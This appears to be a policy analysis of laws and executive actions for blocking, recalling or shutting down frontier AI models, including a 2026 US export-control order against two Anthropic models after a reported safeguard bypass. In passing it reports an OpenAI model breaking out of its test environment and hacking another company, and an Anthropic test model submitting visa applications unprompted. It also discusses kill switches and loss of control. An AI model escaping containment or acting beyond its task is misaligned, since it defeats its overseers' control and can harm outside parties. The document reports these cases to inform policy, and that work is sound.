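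The bill requires developers to take part in the program before they release a model, but it does not clearly require them to hold back a model with alarming test results. It leaves that question for later. Its text on congress.wiki calls for a plan that uses the test results to recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements. This order would let Congress see what the tests could detect before permission to release depended on them, but a dangerous model could appear in the meantime.

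### Government standards with a power to block

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published the draft text on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues write that it would require models to meet safety standards set by the government and let the Secretary of Commerce block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. They describe the MONITOR Act, by contrast, as requiring approval. The difference suggests that, under the SAFE AI Act, a model that met the standards could be released unless the Secretary objected.

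More unusually, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any deployment, internal or external. They could see a model months before its public launch, without waiting for a report to learn that it existed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. It limits how long an inspector can stay at one site, because people who work alongside a company's staff for years may start to see things as the staff do. An AI agency would face the same risk, and developers might also hire its best evaluators.

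The draft would also give CAISI power over development before there is anything to release. CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources used to develop frontier models. It could also require them to keep a specified level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. None of the other proposals discussed here offers a comparable power. The power would be hard to use, because CAISI would first need a measure of capability that developers could not easily game.

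Most of these measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, companies would not have to meet most requirements until January 2029. Under its own policy, Anthropic would publish three to six risk reports in that time. An agency needs time to write standards and hire evaluators, but it could place the first evaluators in companies well before finishing the standards.

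The Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes this as "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." For the first year and a half, the government could stop a model in an emergency but not for failing a standard. A model with a small chance of causing an epidemic at some point in the next year might never qualify as an immediate danger.

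Senate negotiators have discussed a similar combination of a general duty and a power to block. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a September account based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

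The negotiators were majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. They had not published a text. They were still discussing how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Their draft would override state AI laws, whereas none of the three leading bills in December would override stronger state laws.

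A duty of care and a power to block can produce different results for the same model. A developer could take every reasonable precaution and still end up with a model too dangerous to release. The developer would have met its duty, and only an official's order would stop the release.

### Bans that developers must apply to themselves

A legislature can also ban dangerous releases without appointing anyone to approve releases. The developer decides whether the ban covers its model and whether to release it, and may have to defend those decisions in court.

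California came close to adopting such a rule in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million to train. It would have forbidden a developer from making one available for commercial or public use if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm." These harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The ban would also have applied to the developer's own use of the model, except for training it, evaluating it or complying with the law.

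California's attorney general could ask a court for an order to stop a violation. Fines were available only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $50 million for a model trained with $500 million of computing power.

American courts often decide whether a risk is unreasonable by comparing it with the benefits of the activity and the cost of making it safer. The hypothetical company could therefore have released its model and argued later that faster medical research justified a 1% chance of disaster. Its candid risk report would have been the prosecution's best evidence. A company that kept poorer records would have been harder to sue, although the written safety protocol that SB 1047 also required was meant to prevent this.

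Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection looks stronger now, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models would probably have fallen below the bill's computing threshold.

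New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the original RAISE Act. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the act defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek a court order, or fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

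The ban was removed, along with much of the original text, in negotiations between legislators and Governor Hochul, who wanted the act to follow California's SB 53, which has no equivalent clause. When Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she presented it as part of a common benchmark with California, so her stated reason for the rewrite was uniformity. Technology companies had also lobbied against the original. A few days before she signed, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, which made a rule found only in New York riskier to defend. It is hard to tell how much the lobbying or the order contributed to the ban's removal.

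Some bans leave less room to argue about what is reasonable. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A developer could not defend a banned system by pointing to its benefits, but it could still argue that its model was not superintelligent, so much would depend on how the law defined superintelligence.

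### Recall and shutdown after release

A power to recall a model or shut it down lets the government act on dangers that nobody noticed before release. Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the main example in force, lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that does not comply faces the same maximum fine as one that refuses to supply information.

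The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI *systems*, the finished products built on models. Withdrawal means preventing further supply, while recall means getting the product back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. For a model that customers reach over the internet, the developer can do both by switching off access.

Article 93 sets a stricter condition for requiring new safeguards than for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, although safeguards are the milder measure. The Commission can require them only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall adds no condition to the general requirement that a measure be necessary and appropriate. A provider facing a recall would no doubt argue that the Commission needs at least as much evidence for the stronger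 measure.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests anything. If the provider offers a commitment to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make it binding and close the matter. Settling this way will often be quicker than a formal dispute, and most providers would probably choose it over a recall.

In the United States, two "kill switch" proposals appeared within eight weeks of each other in 2026. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced one of them on July 23, days after an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Fines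 could reach $2 million a day for a company without a working kill switch and $20 million a day for one that ignored a shutdown order. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

The second proposal came from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. According to *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026), Kennedy planned to introduce a bill on September 16 requiring developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. That requirement alone would not let an official decide when to use the mechanism. The Lieu–Moran bill includes both the mechanism and the authority to order its use, which makes sense because an order to shut down a model is of little use if the company cannot carry it out. In 2024, SB 1047 included a similar technical requirement that developers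 be able to fully shut down a model before they began training it.

An order to "limit" a model may be more useful than one to shut it down. A hospital or power company might depend on a model that has also helped a criminal, and removing one feature or suspending some accounts could be enough to stop the misuse. But limits work only if the company has the tools to apply them. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time.

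### Why fines do not always stop a release

A fine that is small compared with the profits from a model can work more like a price. A developer interested only in money would release a model when

$$G > \pi F$$

where $G$ is its expected gain, $\pi$ the probability that it has to pay, and $F$ the fine. If SB 1047 had been law, a developer facing a maximum fine of $50 million and a 50% chance of paying it would have expected to lose $25 million. A successful frontier model could earn that in a few days.

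The maximum EU fine is 3% of a large company's worldwide annual revenue, or about 11 days' worth. The Lieu–Moran fine grows with each day of disobedience, which makes it a stronger deterrent, but a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day. A fine of $20 million a day would be roughly 15% of that. Most companies would still obey, since open defiance would alarm customers and investors and invite harsher measures.

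A court order is harder than a fine to treat as a business expense. A company that continues after a judge orders it to stop is in contempt of court, and the judge can keep raising the penalty until it complies. A fine therefore works best when a court uses it to enforce a ban or an order.

### A model that stays inside the company

A licence that applies only to release would not cover Anthropic's unreleased Model 2. Refusing a licence might even encourage internal use, because the company could not sell the finished model but could still use it to speed up its research. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as requiring approval before release, so Model 2 may well fall outside it. China's measures expressly exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

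The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Evaluators would test a model before internal deployment, and the government could set conditions on how companies use AI in research. The Secretary's power to block a release is clearer than the power to block internal use, but a model would have to meet the standards for both.

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act also covered internal use, with large exceptions. SB 1047's ban would have applied to a developer using Model 2 to write ordinary software. It probably would also have applied to generating data to train a successor, since the exception was for training the model itself. A cyber evaluation, like the one in which the OpenAI model hacked another company, would normally have been exempt.

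EU officials would struggle to use Article 93 on a model that its developer uses only internally, because the measures it lists mostly concern supply to others, such as withdrawing a model from the market. A shutdown order under the Lieu–Moran bill seems better suited, because an unreleased model can escape its developer's control as easily as a released one. For such an order to work, CISA would have to write its rules to cover unreleased models, and officials would have to find out that something had gone wrong.

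### A model whose weights are public

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can run it on their own computers. The government can use a licence requirement or a waiting period to hold back such a model before publication. Afterwards, it can make the developer take down its copy and press hosting services to do the same, but it cannot retrieve the files people have already downloaded. If 100,000 people had copies and 99% of them obeyed a recall, 1,000 people would still have copies, and they might be the ones with the worst intentions.

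A built-in kill switch would not solve the problem, because a skilled user could remove it along with the other safeguards. SB 1047's shutdown requirement reflected this limit by covering only copies the developer controlled. A ban on unreasonably risky releases is stronger, because the developer has to consider before publication what strangers might do with the weights, including retraining the model to answer questions it used to refuse.

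The case for acting before release is therefore strongest for models with public weights. An agency with limited staff could require approval for these models and rely on shutdown orders for models that stay on the developer's servers. This would put a heavier burden on companies that share their models openly and on researchers who benefit from those models. It would also do little to stop people from downloading the weights of a foreign developer with no business in the country.

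### A release to selected partners

Laws differ on whether a developer has released a model when it gives some companies access before offering it to everyone. Under the original RAISE Act, making a model available to even one outside party counted as deployment. SB 1047 covered "commercial" as well as public use, so giving paying partners access would have counted. The EU rules cover a model supplied in the course of business, even free of charge, but China's measures would probably not cover a service offered only to companies.

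If early access does not count as release, a developer could expand it from 40 partners to 4,000 without the licence. If it does count, the developer needs full approval before collecting some of the evidence that would help officials decide.

Drug law offers a way to handle both problems. A company can usually begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies to the FDA, unless the agency puts the trial on hold, but it needs the agency's approval before it can sell the drug. An AI law could likewise allow a limited release after a short wait and require approval for general release. The limited release would come with a cap on the number of users and a duty to report problems. This cap would have to count the partners' customers, because one partner could build the model into a product with millions of users.

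### An update to a released model

Developers change their models after release, sometimes by retraining them and sometimes by adding a tool or adjusting a filter. A licence that covered the original model forever would soon be out of date, but a licence for every change would overwhelm the office. On average, the number of reviews under way at once is

$$N = \lambda W$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of submissions per year and $W$ the length of a review in years. If six developers each released three new models a year and a review took 30 days, the office would have one or two reviews open at a time. If each developer also had to submit 24 updates a year, it would have about 13.

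Lawmakers usually try to separate large changes from small ones. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that computation from any "subsequent substantial modification" counts toward whether a model is a frontier model under the July FRONTIER Act. Computation is a poor test of danger because letting a model run code on the internet requires no training but could greatly increase the harm it can do, and removing a safeguard takes even less effort.

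The FDA has a better method for handling changes to medical devices. Since 2022, American law has let a manufacturer submit a plan of future changes and, once the FDA approves it, make those changes without applying again. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could get advance permission for routine retraining within tested limits, but would need another review to add new tools or weaken safeguards. Under China's 2024 technical document, providers are to repeat their own security assessment after an important update.

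Powers that apply after release handle updates more easily, because an official can judge the model as it is on the day of the order. They are also the only remedy when the model stays the same but the danger grows, for example because users find a way around a safeguard. To cover such cases, a licence would need a clause allowing the government to suspend it.

### The instruments compared

Two more proposals include blocking powers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July FRONTIER Act, which provides for emergency orders, as pending in committee. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October that would let the government block a model's release or use in narrow circumstances, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

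| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Who decides | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MONITOR Act** | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 | Planned release of an advanced model | Government, using IVO evaluations | Unclear; the approval rule concerns release |
| **China's Interim Measures** | In force since August 2023 | Public service that could influence opinion or mobilize people | Cyberspace Administration of China | No |
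| **SAFE AI Act: standards and power to block** | Discussion draft; would start 18 months after enactment | Failure to meet standards, or unacceptable danger | Secretary of Commerce, with government evaluators | Yes for testing and standards; less clear for blocking |
| **SAFE AI Act: emergency orders** | Discussion draft; would start almost immediately | Serious and immediate danger | Secretary of Commerce | Probably |
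| **Senate draft reported in September** | No published text in September | Model judged unsafe | Government, with a challenge in federal court | Unknown |
| **California SB 1047** | Vetoed in September 2024 | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer, then a court | Yes, except training and evaluation |
| **Original RAISE Act clause** | Removed before the law took effect | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer, then a court | Yes, with similar exceptions |
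| **EU AI Act, Article 93** | Enforceable since August 2026 | Measure is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Doubtful if the model never reaches the market |
| **Lieu–Moran kill switch bill** | Introduced in the House on July 23 | Emergency, including loss of control | Department of Homeland Security | Probably; CISA would set the coverage |
| **Kennedy kill switch bill** | Planned for introduction on September 16 | None; developers must build a shutdown mechanism | No official decision reported | Unclear |
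| **July FRONTIER Act: emergency orders** | Pending in House committee; revised version announced in November | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | IVO reviews cover it; less clear for orders |
| **Anthropic's October draft** | Circulated to lawmakers | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control | Commerce Department | Probably, since it covers "use" |

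## How the US government reviewed and restricted releases in 2026

In June 2026, before Congress had passed any of these bills, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to force two frontier models off the market. By August, the government had also written secret rules for reviewing models before release. Hashim and colleagues describe the resulting practice as, in effect, approval before release, and say the MONITOR Act would formalize it.

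### An executive order that ruled out licensing

According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the Trump administration spent its first year dismantling President Biden's AI safety policies. It changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, then announced that a task force from several agencies would test models before release, *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported. People at the leading companies told Axios they were cooperating, partly to avoid harsher measures.

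On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release so officials can check them for national security risks, especially advanced hacking abilities. A group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) had until early August to write the detailed framework. Lobbyists reportedly got the review period shortened from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

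The order says it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The policy consultant De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the order could not have created such a requirement by itself, because a president needs powers that Congress has already granted.

### Three days on the market

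On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

The law firm HSF Kramer writes that Anthropic had already given the government a preview of Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards.

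Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, then found a way around those safeguards. It took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was following Mythos because large banks planned to use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. It had 90 minutes to comply, sources told Axios. It could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models online.

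American export rules can apply inside the country because they treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. HSF Kramer links it to the Commerce Department's growing use of "is informed" letters, which tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular product. The directive probably worked the same way, since The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* says the department later dropped a "licence requirement." Such a letter needs no public comment and can take effect on receipt.

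The order's legality is unclear. HSF Kramer cites a June 18 Politico report that the restrictions might be unlawful. One apparent difficulty is that export law has mostly dealt with people who obtain a product or technology itself, whereas Fable's users send requests to a server and get answers back without ever receiving the model. Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than go to court. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued.

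### The reasons and the evidence

According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. The company wrote that evening that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had also reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order.

*US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that night that the White House had not immediately commented. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The administration's stated reason was that hostile actors might get past the safeguards and misuse the models, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

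Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws without a bypass. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. If that is right, the order blocked very little that attackers could not get elsewhere.

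However, Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a product to defend. The tests also covered only what Amazon had found. An official could reasonably have worried that one gap in the safeguards pointed to others, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a way to defeat the safeguards broadly.

Anthropic's stronger argument was about consistency. It wrote that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so recalling models over any such weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments." The government left on sale the other models that Anthropic said could do the same thing. It did not publish a reason for treating them differently, though it may have had a good one.

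The two sides were already in a dispute. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the resulting litigation was still under way. Albergotti raised the possibility of political retribution on the first night. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. That could mean officials tried a milder approach first, or that they punished the company for refusing.

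In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concedes that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have issued a similar one. But it argues that the feud and the secrecy leave little reason to give officials the benefit of the doubt.

### What Anthropic agreed to

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, but only for users the government had approved.

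The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks," according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). In a public post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5," although the president had signed an order four weeks earlier disclaiming any approval requirement.

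Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported bypass more than 99% of the time. Fable also began refusing more harmless requests. Some users complained that it blocked basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

The company also made commitments about future models:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, with staff to help the evaluators.
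- It will quickly tell officials about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide research teams and computing power for joint work on AI security.
- It will help develop a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

An order about one weakness in one Anthropic product led to promises that apply to the company's future models. Anthropic says these promises build partly on its existing work with the government.

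Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. It would score how far a bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the June bypass would score low on the first criterion. With an agreed scale, officials could have announced in advance the score at which they would act, and the dispute would have been about whether the bypass reached that score, which both sides could test.

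### OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and shared the partners' names with the government. OpenAI said officials had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

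OpenAI had an obvious reason to agree. Suppose a developer cares only about lost business. It should accept a requested delay of $d$ days when

$$d < p\,r\,s$$

where $p$ is the probability that refusing leads to a shutdown, $s$ the length of the shutdown in days, and $r$ the cost of a day's shutdown relative to a day's delay. GPT-5.6 waited 12 days for its green light, and Fable was offline for 19. If the daily costs were equal, OpenAI would have done better to agree if it thought a shutdown was more than 63% likely. A shutdown after launch disrupts customers who already depend on the model, so it probably costs more. If it cost twice as much per day, the figure would fall to 32%.

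The Center for American Progress calls this a de facto licensing system, and HSF Kramer also questions how voluntary the review is. That label describes companies' incentives better than it describes the law, because the executive order sets no penalty for releasing a model without review. To punish a company for refusing review, officials would need another power, such as the export controls they used in June.

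### CAISI and the secret framework

The administration reportedly finished its review framework in early August but did not publish it. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the process remained confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot reliably count how many later releases the government delayed or changed.

Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, tested Fable's safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong." That is surprising praise for the original safeguards, whose weakness had led to the order. CAISI itself has not published its tests. Days after the president signed the executive order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports of its assessments, according to De Mooy.

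In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped (Associated Press, in ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It lost one director in April within days of the appointment. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of CAISI's parent institute was still filling in as director in November.

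In October, the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to White House officials instead of the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Others thought the move could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, and any interference would be hard to detect without published assessments.

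The center also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump has told the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

### The SI Force

The Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) is a White House task force that Trump announced on October 4, days after AI company leaders signed an accord with him. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor.

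The task force has no evident power to give companies orders. Trump did not say what powers it would have when he announced it, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), though Trump has called it "morally binding." The task force's members do have legal powers in their other jobs. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that publicly promised an audit and never arranged one.

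On October 15, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system through which companies warn the government about hacks, bypasses and other problems. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action."

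On December 3, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to dates for commitments in the accord. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the commitments are voluntary and have no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

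### The June order as a review

The June order included little of what a careful review would involve. Such a review would start with a report on the model and a chance for the developer to answer questions. The decision would then apply a stated standard, give written reasons and allow an appeal.

| Part of a review | What happened in June |
|---|---|
| **Report** | Officials acted on Amazon's findings about Fable, after earlier access to the model from Anthropic |
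| **Questions to the developer** | Officials reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable, but Anthropic describes no written questions about the bypass |
| **Stated standard** | The government published none |
| **Written reasons** | The letter cited national security without details, according to Anthropic |
| **Appeal** | Anthropic's statements mention none; it negotiated with the officials who had restricted its models |

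An emergency can justify skipping some of these steps. If officials believed that attackers were about to use the bypass, they could not wait ten business days for a reply. They could still have given their reasons once the models were offline, when doing so would not have delayed the shutdown.

The decision might also have been different if officials had first asked Anthropic whether other public models could do the same thing. This was the main dispute, and Anthropic had an answer within hours of the order. If officials had asked a day earlier, CAISI could have checked that answer over the weekend while Anthropic temporarily blocked the relevant requests. The government might still have issued the order, but it would have known what the order would achieve.

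Critics objected mostly to how improvised this process was. "Things feel very ad hoc," Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." It had already taken that position on legislation, so the dispute gave it a reason to complain and also helped it argue for such a law.

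### Five questions about the voluntary reviews

De Mooy accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable. She judges the process by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it.

One issue is which models the review covers. The government intends to classify the benchmarks it uses to decide. De Mooy replies that export rules for encryption and computer hardware have long had public thresholds, even though the government kept its assessment methods secret. A developer should be able to predict before training ends whether its model will need a review.

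De Mooy also asks how long a review can last and what happens when that time ends. The executive order allows up to 30 days, but the GPT-5.6 case left it unclear when the period starts, what justifies an extension, and whether the developer may release the model once the period ends. She wants release to be the default unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons.

The government also has not published how it chooses the roughly 100 organizations that have early access to new models. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a president who secretly lets one political party use a new model before an election and excludes the other. No one has reported such a case, but a losing party would find it hard to prove.

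De Mooy's last two questions are how a developer can challenge a decision and what the public will learn. She asks for a written explanation, an appeal to a different authority, and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, none of which would reveal how to attack a model.

The Commerce Department issued the June order outside the voluntary process, three days after release, so good answers to all five questions would not have prevented it. Another weakness of the reviews is that they are tied to launches. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that companies' commercial incentives could make testing before release rushed. She suggested assessing the most capable models inside each company about once a quarter, which would also cover systems like Anthropic's Model 2.

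### How far the June case can be generalized

The June case leaves little doubt that the government can remove a major model within hours and without a new law. Removal was easy in this case because Anthropic is an American company, ran the model under its own control and obeyed at once.

The order also relied on a power designed for other purposes, which fit this problem badly. Officials were concerned about a gap in the safeguards, but the order restricted access by nationality. Under its terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while Anthropic's foreign engineers could not help repair it. Chatham House adds that restricting foreign access shuts out other countries' AI safety institutes and allied defenders. The EU had secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June and lost it days later.

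Outsiders cannot tell from this case whether Fable was dangerous enough to recall. The government has not published its evidence. The absence of a known disaster is only weak evidence that the model was safe, since the original version was on sale for just three days and the version that returned had a new filter. Outsiders also cannot tell how much the security concern and the feud with Anthropic each influenced the decision, because both would have given officials a reason to act.

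The case is also a poor guide to other catastrophic risks, because software flaws are unusually easy to check. Anthropic could give the same task to eight other models and compare the results within two weeks. If the dispute had been about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, neither side could have tested the claim so directly, and 19 days might not have been enough to resolve it.

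## Should a government be able to prohibit release?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a government should be able to prohibit release. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He favors regulating frontier models the way the FAA regulates American aviation. Developers would put their models through technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

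American law treats cars, drugs and aircraft differently. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and sell them without asking permission, though the regulator can order a recall. A drug company needs approval, based on trials in people, before it can sell a drug. An aircraft manufacturer needs the FAA to certify each design, and the agency can also ground aircraft later, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. Road crashes kill about 40,000 Americans a year, so the number of deaths does not by itself decide which system a country chooses.

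Aircraft are a good comparison in that passengers cannot judge the danger for themselves. The comparison is weaker on evidence, because an airliner does one job, engineers can bend a wing until it breaks, and investigators have learned from a century of crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people on board. Learning about AI catastrophes that way would be too dangerous. An AI regulator would therefore have more reason to act before an accident, but would know less about the risks when it did. Amodei adds that the most powerful systems may one day resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules than he now proposes.

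The case for the power depends on five claims:

1. Some releases could cause catastrophic harm.
2. Nobody could undo some of that harm.
3. Developers in competition will sometimes release a dangerous model anyway.
4. Reports and fines alone will not stop them.
5. A government can pick out the dangerous releases well enough.

### Whether a release could do catastrophic and lasting harm

Anthropic's most concrete evidence of danger concerns hacking. Its announcement *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which has the same title as the essay, reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic also warns that models without safeguards could make biological weapons substantially easier to develop.

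Similar warnings have proved wrong before. When a company announced in 2010 that it had made a life form from a computer-designed genome, Congress held a hearing, and commentators imagined amateurs building pandemic viruses at home. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that the predicted disasters did not happen. In a 2023 exercise at MIT that they also discuss, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about pandemic pathogens and got alarming answers. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia. They concluded that the added risk from the models was unclear, and that governments might achieve more by controlling laboratories and raw materials.

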